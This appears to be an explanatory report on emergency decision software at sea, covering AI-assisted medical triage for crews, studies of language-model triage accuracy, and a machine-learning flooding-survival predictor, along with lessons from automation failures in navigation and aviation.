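Most cases are routine. In 2023 the six services advised treatment on board alone in about 57% of cases and non-urgent treatment ashore in about 32%. A program could therefore give good advice in most cases and still give bad advice in the few where a patient might die. For example, VIKAND, a company that sells medical services to shipping, reports that heart disease accounts for about 5% of its consultations but 10% of its disembarkations.

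The share of Danish patients whom ships evacuated or urgently disembarked fell from 13% at first to about 5% from 2020 onward. Biesenbach and colleagues suggest that training and emergency physicians helped, but they also point out that crews now call about milder complaints, which lowers the percentage even if no decision improves. The study has no data on what happened to the patients who stayed on board, so we can't tell whether some of them should have left. Language models can't have caused the fall, because it came before the first widely used chatbots.

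Comparisons between countries are also difficult. In 2023 urgent disembarkations made up about 14% of Italian cases, 6% of Danish cases and most British cases. The British service deals mainly with offshore installations. The ITF Seafarers' Trust attributes the differences to the kinds of vessel and how easily each can reach treatment. A seller who shows that ships with its software evacuate fewer patients also has to show that their patients and routes were similar to those of ships without it.

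### Where software can enter, and who checks it

| Task for the software | A typical error | Who can check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring the record | Omits a symptom, or enters an examination nobody did | The officer, by going through the record with the patient |
| Translating | Turns "no pain when pressed" into "pain when pressed" | A crew member who speaks both languages, if there is one |
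| Reading an ECG or photograph | Misses a heart attack, or finds one in a bad recording | The doctor ashore, if the ship sends the original |
| Judging urgency | Rates a dangerous condition as able to wait | The doctor ashore, if the officer calls whatever the rating |
| Advising the crew directly | Recommends the wrong medicine or dose | Only the officer, unless a doctor sees the advice before anyone acts |

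Structuring the record can mislead the doctor, although it looks like the safest of these tasks. A messy e-mail shows the doctor that the officer is unsure. If a language model turns that e-mail into a tidy clinical summary, the doctor may assume that someone competent examined the patient. The doctor should therefore receive the officer's own words along with the summary, and the summary should list what nobody examined.

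A translation error is harder to catch. The officer can ask the question again in different words or have the program translate its own output back, but it may make the same error in both directions. A printed card in the crew's languages, checked in advance by a doctor and a native speaker, is probably more reliable for the few questions that determine whether to evacuate.

Reading an ECG (electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) is a better use for software, because the full recording can be sent ashore for a heart specialist to check if a program on board marks it as abnormal. Most of the experience so far is with people reading ECGs, not software. *Telemedicine Services for the Arctic* (2017), a review, cites a project by the medical department of Saipem, an offshore contractor, which concluded that remote readings could prevent many unnecessary evacuations.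 In a press release, the company VIKAND describes a 60-year-old crew member who had chest pain in a remote region. Its clinicians had the crew check his symptoms, blood pressure and ECG twice a day for nearly two weeks, adjusted his medicines and got him to the scheduled port without a diversion. This is one favourable case, chosen by the company, and the press release doesn't mention AI.

Ultrasound depends on the skill of the person holding the probe. If an untrained officer fails to capture the appendix in the image, no program can find it there. *Telemedicine to Improve Medical Care of Fishermen in Pelagic Fisheries* (2025), a narrative review, describes handheld scanners that send images ashore by satellite, and lists connection and training among the obstacles.

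### The tools built for ships

Marine Doctor comes from the Italian TMAS, the International Radio Medical Centre in Rome. As Battineni and colleagues describe it, the captain enters the patient's details, the ship's position and measurements such as pulse, temperature and oxygen level. The captain then answers questions about symptoms, with labelled pictures for those who don't know the anatomical terms. The program sends the answers to the doctor on duty, who decides on the treatment. Its developers call it an expert system, meaning a rule-based program, and describe no machine learning.

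One feature does give advice before a doctor has seen the case. As soon as the captain submits the request, the program displays first aid for the illness that the questionnaire covers. This helps when treatment is urgent, but a captain who fills in the indigestion questionnaire could get first aid for indigestion while the patient is having a heart attack. A fixed warning about chest pain at the top of every questionnaire would reduce that risk without any AI.

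Marina Health, a Danish prototype, uses AI mainly to conduct the medical conversation and record it. According to Hansen, it guides seafarers step by step through a medical questionnaire, copes with different accents and filters out noise. It was trained on anonymised maritime cases and standardised records. Peter Biesenbach, lead author on the thirty-year Danish study, developed it with the engineer Adrian Radomski, and it is now a company spun out of their university. The design addresses real places where information gets lost, especially through language differences. But the claims that it improves safety and avoids misunderstandings come from its developers, and Hansen's article gives no error rates.

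South Korea has gone furthest in trying such systems at sea. Kim (2026), writing in a Korean business newspaper, reports that the fisheries ministry started a "Doctor-Link" pilot on 14 May for about 100 fishing vessels from Jeju, with around 1,000 crew. It will run until the end of 2026. Some of these boats work more than 640 kilometres from land for over 40 days. The pilot offers health checks before and during the voyage, remote consultations with prescriptions, and a doctor's help in emergencies. The ministry plans to monitor the crew's health with AI and low-orbit satellites, but Kim's article doesn't explain what the AI will do. If the pilot helps, most of the benefit may come from the satellite link and the doctor rather than the AI, and the ministry will only be able to tell if it records the effect of each separately.

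The German MediSea guide is a useful comparison because it appears to use no AI. Ship Management International's *New medical offline tool offers practical, immediate support for crews* describes it as a free mobile version of the medical handbook for German-flagged ships, with search, audio and video in German and English. It works offline, and its developers tell crews to seek professional advice when they need it. MediSea can't adapt to an unusual patient, but it gives the same instructions every time, and doctors can review every page before a ship sails. Any language model for crews should have to outperform this guide in testing, since outperforming no guide at all would be too easy.

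None of the four has published patient outcomes. Nobody has shown that patients on ships with these tools recover more often, or that fewer of them wait too long to get to a hospital.

### What language models have done with lay people on land

The nearest evidence comes from patients and clinics ashore. In a randomised trial from Oxford that appeared early in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of common medical problems and asked them whether and where they would seek care. Some could consult a language model, while others used whatever they would normally use. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models gave accurate diagnoses and advice on urgency when they received the full description themselves, but were much less accurate when people had to describe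 the case to them.

Both the users and the models contributed to the drop. Users left out important facts or misread the models' answers. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single word, or gave different advice for similar symptoms. A ship's officer using the same kind of model could run into the same problems. However, the models in the trial must date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published trial of lay users with models released in 2026. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a new trial can show whether users give them better answers.

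Another 2026 study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a model's judgement of urgency without a human user. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, to OpenAI's consumer health service, which then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. For each of the 960 answers, the service had to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

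In the result that made the news, the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it rated them as less urgent than they were. That is 33 of 64 answers, all about just two conditions. The service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, it under-triaged none. The under-triage rate for the two sets combined is 17%. Both percentages depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is a failure rate for emergencies in general. The pattern still fits a danger at sea, where a patient who can talk and drink looks stable to an untrained officer and then gets worse overnight.

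The service also erred in the other direction, sending people to a doctor in 65% of answers about conditions they could safely watch at home. When the case included measurements, examination findings or test results, 66% of these answers were right, against 5% when it did not. An officer who takes a full set of readings might avoid some needless alarm. But readings can also give false reassurance. All five mistakes about ketoacidosis came in versions with test results, and in several of them the service cited normal values as reassuring.

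Remarks that played down the symptoms also affected the answers. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, 13% of answers shifted when such a remark was included, compared with 3% when it was not. Officers do write remarks like "probably just seasick". The form should have a separate place for opinions, and a tester should run the same case with and without them.

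According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that people use the service in conversation and can answer its questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. With the original wording and answer format, the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. When the same rewritten message ended by requiring a one-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

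Graders put all the under-triaged prose answers in the "24 to 48 hours" category, usually because the model had advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. About 60% of all the prose answers contained such conditions, for example a high blood sugar reading. A four-letter scale can't record such conditional advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it, and they didn't let the models hold a conversation. Their result is a good reason to distrust any single under-triage percentage, but it doesn't show that the models are safe.

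For a ship, missing measurements may matter more than the format. In the prose answers, the models' urgency ratings were acceptable in 85% of cases with measurements and 73% of cases with symptoms alone. With symptoms alone, the errors also leaned slightly towards under-triage. If a model's advice is to evacuate a patient whose blood sugar is above a certain level, and nobody on board can measure it, the crew needs to know what to do without the reading.

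The answer scale in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test doesn't fit a ship. For appendicitis, they accepted either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "now" as correct. On a ship five days from port, neither is possible without a diversion or a helicopter, so a model could get full marks for advice the master can't use. A maritime version of the test would need to use the options a TMAS doctor chooses from, and give the model the ship's position and a list of what is in its medicine chest.

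### What they have done with trained clinicians

Results are better when the user is a clinician. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a program called AI Consult that reads the notes during each visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must look at before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the program, which ran on GPT-4o. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the program. How patients reported feeling afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

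*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) then tested the program more strictly, in a randomised trial. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, again with GPT-4o, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. According to ReachMD, a medical news service, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, a difference well within chance. The clinicians' decisions and notes improved, but this trial, the best available, showed no measurable benefit to patients.

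That is weaker evidence against the program than it sounds, because few patients in primary care do badly and a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that detecting such a benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. The six services in the 2023 report would need about seven years to see that many. Researchers studying care at sea will therefore have to measure something more frequent, such as how often the first message contains everything the doctor needs, although this is only indirectly related to survival.

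Penda's design may be more useful to ships than its results. Its earlier version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The newer version checks every visit automatically and raises a red alert when vital signs such as pulse or blood pressure are missing. On a ship, the same check for missing vital signs could run before a message is sent, while the patient is still with the officer. It needs no medical judgement from the model, and a fixed rule would be enough for the basic readings.

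### Is the officer more like a patient or a clinician?

The clinical officers in Kenya had three years of training and a supervised year in practice. The program commented on notes they had written, and they could usually tell if it suggested something absurd. Hansen's chief officer, who had a two-week course, is badly prepared both to give the model the facts it needs and to judge its answer. In this respect he is much closer to the members of the public in the Oxford trial, so the poor results with lay users are the better guide to advice that goes straight to the crew.

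The match with an officer at sea isn't exact. An officer has the real patient in front of him, not a written description, and can take a pulse, ask more questions and check again in an hour. He works from a form and a handbook, which should reduce omissions. But he is reporting someone else's pain, perhaps through two languages, at the end of a long watch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, an announcement from the institution behind the ChatGPT Health test, lists use in languages other than English among the subjects for later research. I expect the officer to do somewhat better than a lay user with the same model, but no trial has tested this.

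The doctor ashore, by contrast, resembles the clinicians in Kenya, so the Penda results apply best to a program that reads the case alongside the TMAS doctor and points out a missing reading or an overlooked diagnosis. Even there, a second opinion doesn't automatically help. Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, gave 124 emergency cases to GPT-4 and to four doctors without training in triage. The model tended to overrate urgency and the doctors to underrate it, so combining their answers might have corrected both errors. But when the doctors saw the model's answers, their agreement with trained staff rose only from 0.68 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 is old by now, but a model's age affects the quality of its own answers more than the difficulty of combining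 two opinions.

If a ship loses its communications link, the crew can no longer consult a remote doctor, and a small model on board may be their only adviser besides the handbook. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that Gemma 2 9B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, judged urgency correctly in 79.5% of cases, against 84.6% for ChatGPT Health. These percentages are consistent with 31 and 33 correct answers out of 39, so the difference may be only two cases. More worrying for a crew, 69.2% of ChatGPT Health's explanations contained substantial fabrication. An officer who can't judge the recommendation will probably judge the explanation instead, and a convincing explanation with invented facts could persuade him to accept a wrong answer.

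### Missed emergencies and unnecessary diversions

Suppose the master has to decide whether to divert for the deckhand with belly pain. Let *p* be the probability that he needs surgery before the next scheduled port, *D* the cost of diverting, and *H* the average extra harm if a patient who needs surgery stays on board. Diverting costs *D* whether or not he turns out to need it. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pH*. On these terms the ship should divert when

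*p* > *D* / *H*.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not industry data. Suppose a diversion costs $100,000 in fuel, port charges and lost time, staying on board raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points for a patient who needs surgery, and the company values a life at $10 million. *H* is then $1 million, and the ship should divert if the probability that the patient needs surgery is above 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary diversions to avoid leaving one such patient on board. If antibiotics from the medicine chest cut the extra risk to 2 points, *H* falls to $200,000 and the threshold rises to 50%.

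In a hypothetical group of 100 patients like him, 20 need surgery. On a strict setting, the software recommends diversion for 80% of those who need surgery and 10% of those who don't. On a sensitive setting, it recommends diversion for 95% and 30% of these groups, respectively.

| Policy | Diversions | Patients wrongly kept on board | Correct decisions | Total cost, *H* = $1 million | Total cost, *H* = $200,000 |
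|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never divert | 0 | 20 | 80 | $20.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Strict setting | 24 | 4 | 88 | $6.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Sensitive setting | 43 | 1 | 75 | $5.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Always divert | 100 | 0 | 20 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

The strict setting produces more correct decisions, but the sensitive setting is better when waiting is very dangerous. When antibiotics work well, the sensitive setting is worse than never diverting.

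A chatbot for the public has a threshold suited to people who live near a hospital, where an unnecessary visit wastes an evening in a waiting room. At sea *D* is far larger, which favours diverting less readily, but *H* is also larger because a patient who gets worse can't reach a surgeon in an hour. Nobody can tell in advance which effect is stronger, so a developer can't assume that a model tuned ashore should be made more cautious, or less, for use at sea. Someone also has to choose the values of *D* and *H* openly, because the shipping company pays for the diversion while the patient bears the risk, and a threshold set by the company alone could favour carrying on.

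The same formula gives a much clearer answer about calling a doctor. The Maritime Labour Convention requires states to make free medical advice available to ships by radio or satellite at all hours, whatever flag they fly. If a call uses $200 of crew time and *H* is $1 million, the officer should call whenever the probability of a serious condition is above 0.02%. Software on board therefore shouldn't advise an officer against calling. More calls would mean more work ashore, but the Danish service handled about 13 new patients a day in 2024 with nine doctors, so a moderate increase looks manageable.

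The master also rarely has to decide at once. If *p* is 8% at noon, just below the threshold, the officer can give antibiotics and examine the deckhand again at two o'clock. If his fever and pulse have risen, *p* might now be 20%. The conditional answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found so hard to score suit this well if the crew can check the conditions. The advice should state which readings to repeat, what change would justify diverting, and the latest time to decide. If the ship will leave helicopter range at six that evening, the crew needs to see that time on the screen.

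## Flooding on passenger ships: predicting how long the ship will stay afloat

When a passenger ship takes on water, the master faces a choice like the one about the deckhand, but it affects everyone on board. The crew can fight the flooding by closing watertight doors, pumping, and moving liquids between tanks. If the engines still work, the ship can head for port or shallow water. Otherwise, the master can order everyone into the lifeboats.

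Waiting too long to evacuate can leave people trapped on a sinking ship. The ferry Estonia capsized and sank within about half an hour in 1994, and 852 of the 989 people on board died. But evacuating a ship that would have stayed afloat also leads to deaths, because people fall, lifeboats hit the hull in heavy seas, and survivors may spend hours in the cold. Evacuation can even sink the ship. When the crew of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad evacuated after a collision in 2018, they left doors and hatches open. Louvros (2025), in *Machine Learning and Case-Based Reasoning for Damage Stability Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Strathclyde, describes this as the decisive factor in the sinking.

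Suppose that abandoning a ship with 2,000 people in a gale would kill 10 of them, and that a capsize with everyone still on board would kill 1,000. If the master had to decide immediately, abandoning would be the better choice whenever the probability of capsize exceeded 1%. The master can usually wait, though, as long as enough time remains to get everyone off. If evacuation takes 60 minutes and the ship will certainly stay afloat for 90, the crew has 30 minutes to learn more. In that time they can gather passengers at the muster stations, and can easily send them back if the flooding stops.

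Evacuation planners compare these two times, which ABS, a classification society, calls the required and available safe egress times in its newsletter *Navigating Emergencies*. IMO's evacuation guidelines allow a required time of 60 minutes on ferries with vehicle decks and 80 on the largest cruise ships. Real evacuations may take longer. ABS points out that conventional analyses often assume orderly movement, whereas families refuse to split up and people walk more slowly on a listing deck.

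The time available to evacuate is also shorter than the time to capsize. IMO requires lifeboat launching gear to work at a list of up to 20 degrees, so the crew may be unable to launch some boats long before the ship turns over. Costa Concordia had a steady list of 15 degrees an hour after it hit rocks in 2012. A useful display would therefore show the time until the list reaches 20 degrees as well as the time to capsize.

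### What the rules already require

SOLAS chapter III, regulation 29, requires every passenger ship to have a "decision support system" for emergencies on the bridge. The minimum is a printed set of emergency plans. The flag administration may also accept a computer that holds the same plans and checklists and lists recommended actions. Neither version has to include predictions.

A separate rule, in chapter II-1, covers passenger ships that are at least 120 metres long or have three or more main fire zones. They must have a stability computer on board or a contract with a support service ashore. The rule first applied to ships built from 2014, and older ships must comply from their first renewal survey after 1 January 2025. IMO's guidelines give the service ashore up to an hour to become operational, which is longer than Estonia took to sink.

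This second rule is meant to help the master return safely to port. A basic stability calculation shows how the ship will float once the water has settled and whether it will remain upright, but not how long the water will take to settle or whether the ship will capsize before then. Not every ship has the sensors needed for a better prediction, since SOLAS requires flooding detection only on passenger ships built from July 2010 that carry 36 or more people.

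### From a hole in the hull to a survival time

The first step in predicting how long a ship will stay afloat is to estimate the position and size of the hole. Software does this using level sensors, which show which compartments are filling and how fast. Without sensors, the crew has to estimate the damage from what they saw and felt.

The software then calculates how the water spreads. In the simplest model, water enters at

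flow = 0.6 × *A* × √(2*gh*),

where *A* is the area of the hole, *h* is its depth below the waterline and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor 0.6 allows for turbulence and friction. A hole of one square metre, three metres down, admits about 4.6 cubic metres a second. A compartment with 2,000 cubic metres of free space would fill in a little over seven minutes at that rate, and in practice more slowly, because the flow falls once the water inside rises above the hole. If the hole is really twice as large, the time halves.

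Next the model has to calculate how water flows through doors, stairwells and ducts. The factor of 0.6 is a rough average for these openings. According to the European Commission, researchers in the EU project Floodstand found better values for passenger ships through experiments. Whether a door is open can matter more than the exact factor. The Greek ferry Express Samina sank in about 50 minutes in 2000 with most or all of its watertight doors open, and a later simulation suggested that it would most likely have survived with most of them closed.

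As the ship leans, water on a wide deck runs to the low side and makes the ship lean further. This makes an open vehicle deck dangerous, and it means the software has to calculate the flooding and the ship's motion together. A simplified simulation can do this fairly quickly. The most detailed kind is too slow to use in an emergency. Louvros cites an estimate that simulating half an hour of flooding would take 200 processors 50 days.

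Developers therefore have two main options. They can run a simplified simulation on board as the sensor readings arrive, or simulate thousands of accidents in advance and have the software use the results. Either way, they can repeat the prediction with slightly different holes and sea conditions to get a range of survival times.

### The Strathclyde system

Louvros ran simulations in advance for a database of 2,518 damage cases, all for one ferry design that is 162 metres long and built for 2,000 passengers. Every case has a static calculation of the damaged ship's final floating position, but only about 250 also have a simulation of the flooding over time, all with the same wave height and loading. Louvros warns that the system may be too optimistic in higher waves.

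The crew enters the length of the damage and rough categories for its position, depth and height, along with any rooms known to be flooded. Two methods then estimate the outcome in parallel. Machine learning models use patterns across the whole database, while case-based reasoning averages the outcomes of the stored accidents most like the new one. An officer can look up those accidents and judge whether they are really similar, but the basis for a trained model's estimate is much harder to check.

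One of the models classifies a ship as survivable or not, using a survival factor between 0 and 1 that SOLAS calculates from the ship's list and remaining stability. Louvros counted anything above 0.7 as survivable. The dangerous cases therefore include ships left with a bad list as well as those that capsize. In cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly tests a model on cases held back from its training, the model was right 87.7% of the time. When it rated a case as survivable, it was right 90.7% of the time, and it recognised 94.3% of the survivable cases. These three figures imply roughly the following results for 1,000 cases:

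| True outcome | Rated survivable | Rated dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable (800) | 754 | 46 |
| Dangerous (200) | 77 | 123 |

The model missed nearly four in ten dangerous cases. It was 87.7% accurate overall, while a program that always answered "survivable" would have been 80% accurate.

Louvros could have reduced these misses by requiring more certainty before the model rated a case as survivable. He reports that raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.76 gave the best balance between missed dangerous cases and false alarms. The score at 0.76 implies that the model would miss at most 26% of dangerous cases, but this result comes from only one split of the data. He kept 0.5 because it was close to the best setting on another measure, the F1 score, which does not count correctly recognised dangerous cases. This choice seems inconsistent with his own advice to avoid false predictions of survival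 even if that means more false alarms.

The case-matching method also tends to underestimate the danger, because most accidents in the database are survivable. In one demonstration the true list was 10.2 degrees, but the three averages ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 degrees, even though the exact case was still in the database. In later tests, Louvros removed the case first, and the method did well on clearly survivable damage, but its predictions for dangerous damage were less certain.

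The prediction of time to capsize is the weakest part. Louvros describes the model trained on the simulated times as having "very low performance" because there were so few simulated times. He then used a model to fill in the missing times, so roughly nine in ten of the times in the database are that model's estimates. The simulations lasted at most 30 minutes, and he artificially stretched the scale to 60 minutes.

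*Machine learning and case based reasoning for real time onboard prediction* (Louvros and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version for the EU project SafePASS. The SafePASS display multiplied the predicted time by a number calculated from the survival factor. Louvros says he did not derive the formula for this number scientifically. With a predicted time of 30 minutes, the result is 52 minutes for a survival factor of 0.7 and about 3 hours 20 minutes for 0.9. A fairly small error in the survival factor could therefore lead a master to think there was no hurry.

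In his main demonstration, a cruise ship hits rocks and the crew first reports a hole 5 metres long. Over ten updates the estimate grows to 53 metres, and by the end both methods predict a capsize in 20 to 30 minutes. In a later run of the same accident, the system detected the danger only after the sixth update, when the estimate had reached 21 metres. Until then its predictions were based on a hole much shorter than the final estimate, and its error bars allowed only for small mistakes in the crew's report.

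The final agreement between the two methods is also weak evidence that the prediction was right, because both draw on the same database and would share its errors. In the static calculation, this ship comes to rest with a list of 15 degrees without capsizing, but waves could still capsize it.

### When two predictors disagree

The thesis combines the two methods in two ways. The first is an average that gives more weight to the method with the smaller stated uncertainty. The second is Dempster's rule, which combines degrees of belief that the ship is in danger or safe, and can leave some belief assigned to neither.

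Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when its sources disagree. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described the classic example in 1979, and it translates easily to a flooding ship. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the ship capsizes within 30 minutes (A), it stays afloat (B), or it sinks slowly and upright over several hours (C). One program gives A 99% and C 1%. The other gives B 99% and C 1%. The rule multiplies each belief of the first program by each belief of the second:

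| | Second program: B, 99% | Second program: C, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| First program: A, 99% | Contradiction, 98.01% | Contradiction, 0.99% |
| First program: C, 1% | Contradiction, 0.99% | C, 0.01% |

It then discards the contradictions and scales up what remains to 100%. Only C remains, so the result is that the ship will certainly sink slowly. Both programs gave this outcome a very low probability, and a master who believed it would think there were hours to spare.

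The arithmetic is valid if both programs are completely reliable, since C is the only outcome that neither has ruled out. But such a strong disagreement is good evidence that at least one of them is wrong. If the developer assumes in advance that each program has a 10% chance of being uninformative, the same rule gives A and B about 47% each and C only 1%, with the rest undecided. The master could see from that result that the programs disagree.

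Louvros's version has only two outcomes, danger and safety, so it can't produce a third that neither method predicted. It can still produce false certainty, because it treats a method's prediction as certain once it is two standard deviations from the danger threshold. The next table applies his formulas to two invented disagreements. Times are in minutes, ± shows the standard deviation, and the danger threshold is his 50 minutes.

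| Machine learning | Case-based reasoning | Weighted average | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ± 4 | 58 ± 4 | 39 ± 2.8 | No result |
| 20 ± 16 | 58 ± 4 | 56 ± 3.9 | Certainly safe |

In the first row, averaging gives a time that neither method supports, with a smaller stated uncertainty than either method gives. Dempster's rule fails there because the two methods contradict each other completely. In the second row, machine learning gives danger a weight of 94%, but the combined result is that the ship is certainly safe, because the other method gives safety a weight of 100%.

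Louvros acknowledges that the rule becomes unreliable when the sources conflict strongly, and he recommends checking them beforehand. But his procedure sets no limit on conflict and makes no allowance for an unreliable source. He also writes that the scaling prevents overconfidence, but here it causes overconfidence. A simple safeguard would be to stop combining the predictions once the conflict passes a set limit, show both of them, and plan for the shorter time.

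The threshold is also shorter than the 60 minutes that IMO's guidelines allow for evacuating a ferry like this one. A ship predicted to capsize in 55 minutes would therefore be classed as safe, even though there might not be time to get everyone off. Louvros says the threshold should exceed the evacuation time, but he couldn't set it much higher because his database stops at 60 minutes.

### Simulated accidents and real ones

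All the damage cases in the database are simulated. Louvros tested his predictions against other simulated cases and against the same cases with small errors added to the crew's report. About 90% of the survival predictions changed by no more than 15% with these errors. This shows that the system is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. He also chose the size of the errors by judgement.

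He reports no comparison of the system's predictions with a real casualty or a model-tank test. Other researchers have compared the underlying flooding simulator, PROTEUS, with model experiments, which is some reason to trust the roughly 250 cases it produced. Those comparisons are little help in judging the times that a model filled in, or how well the system would work on another ship.

The survival factor, which both methods try to predict, is itself an approximation. Louvros cites a 2009 study led by the European Maritime Safety Agency that compared the formula for this factor with experiments and found that they differed on the sea states a damaged ship could withstand. In some cases the formula appeared to underestimate the ship's chances, so a model that reproduced it perfectly could still result in advice to abandon a ship that would have stayed afloat.

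## Recorded failures in navigation, aviation, hospitals and road vehicles

Most emergency software for ships, including Louvros's flooding system, has little or no record in real accidents. There is more experience of automation failures in ship navigation, aviation, hospitals and road vehicles, and investigators and researchers have traced some of them step by step. The table sorts four of these failures by what went wrong in the system.

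| What went wrong | Case | What the software did | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good input disappeared unnoticed | Cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995 | Steered the ship | No |
| The software acted on one faulty sensor | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pushed the aircraft's nose down | No |
| A model did badly in new places | Epic sepsis model, from 2018 | Warned hospital staff | Yes |
| A real hazard got no response in time | Uber test car, 2018 | Drove the car | Very probably, in part |

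These categories don't cover everything. The alarm flood on Viking Sky, for example, fits none of them.

### A position without a satellite signal

Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind and current. Over the next 34 hours the ship drifted west at about half a knot, then ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

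The receiver indicated the change in four ways, and none of them alerted the officers:

- It chirped for one second, but it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably couldn't hear it.
- It showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen. The officers knew what these meant but testified that they hadn't seen them, although they read positions off the same screen every hour.
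- It marked its data as invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer and didn't check that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite position to send blank fields.
- It closed a switch that could have triggered a louder alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

As a safeguard, the autopilot also kept a separate dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. With the cable loose, however, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they still agreed as the ship drifted away from both. The positions that the officers plotted on the chart also agreed, because they came from the same receiver. Earlier GPS dropouts had usually set off the loud alarm, and the officers had come to take the absence of that alarm as a sign that the signal was good.

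The ship also carried an independent source of position, Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters ashore. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB concluded that an alarm comparing it with the GPS might have prevented the accident. The depth sounder might have given 40 minutes' warning, but its alarm was still set to zero, the harbour setting.

Testing each device separately would probably not have exposed the fault, because the receiver and the autopilot both worked as their makers intended. The NTSB thinks a failure modes and effects analysis probably would have. In this method, engineers work out how each component could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system. The NTSB wanted shipowners to repeat the analysis whenever connected equipment changed. A cruder test would have been to unplug the antenna and watch the main console, where the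 display would have looked the same as before.

The same fault could easily occur in engine monitoring. Suppose a bearing's temperature sensor fails, and the software fills the gap with an estimate of 62°C based on engine load and oil temperature. An anomaly detector that predicts the bearing temperature from the same two inputs also gets 62°C. The values match, so the screen stays green even if the bearing is at 95°C. The software should show the reading as missing and not count it as evidence that the engine is healthy.

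### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later a similar malfunction caused another MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157. The software at fault was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. As the aviation website AirlineRatings explains, Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high. It did this by automatically pushing the nose down.

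Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor on the Lion Air flight to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). The sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down in response. The investigators' 322-page report names no single cause, according to Bellamy (2019) of Aviation Today. It lists 89 findings, including a misaligned sensor, poor training and reporting by pilots, flaws in the design of MCAS and weak oversight of its certification.

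MCAS was ordinary automation, and its response would have been reasonable if the sensor reading had been correct. Testing with correct readings would therefore not have exposed the problem. MCAS needed fault injection, in which engineers deliberately feed a false value into the system, here in a flight simulator. The pilots in such a test should be ordinary airline pilots who don't know which fault is coming, because investigators also blamed false assumptions about how pilots would respond (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). Boeing said afterwards that it had changed how the angle-of-attack sensors feed information to the cockpit and had improved manuals and training.

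With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is wrong, so it should usually stop acting automatically and tell the crew. A third sensor lets it go with the majority, but the majority may be wrong if two sensors share a fault, as Viking Sky's tank sensors did.

The closest equivalent on a ship is probably a program that corrects a list by moving water between ballast tanks. Suppose its only tilt sensor sticks at 5 degrees to port while the ship is upright. The program pumps water to starboard and, because the reading doesn't change, keeps pumping until the ship lists dangerously to starboard. If the program only gave advice, an officer could check the tilt with a weight on a string before opening a valve.

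### A sepsis model in new hospitals

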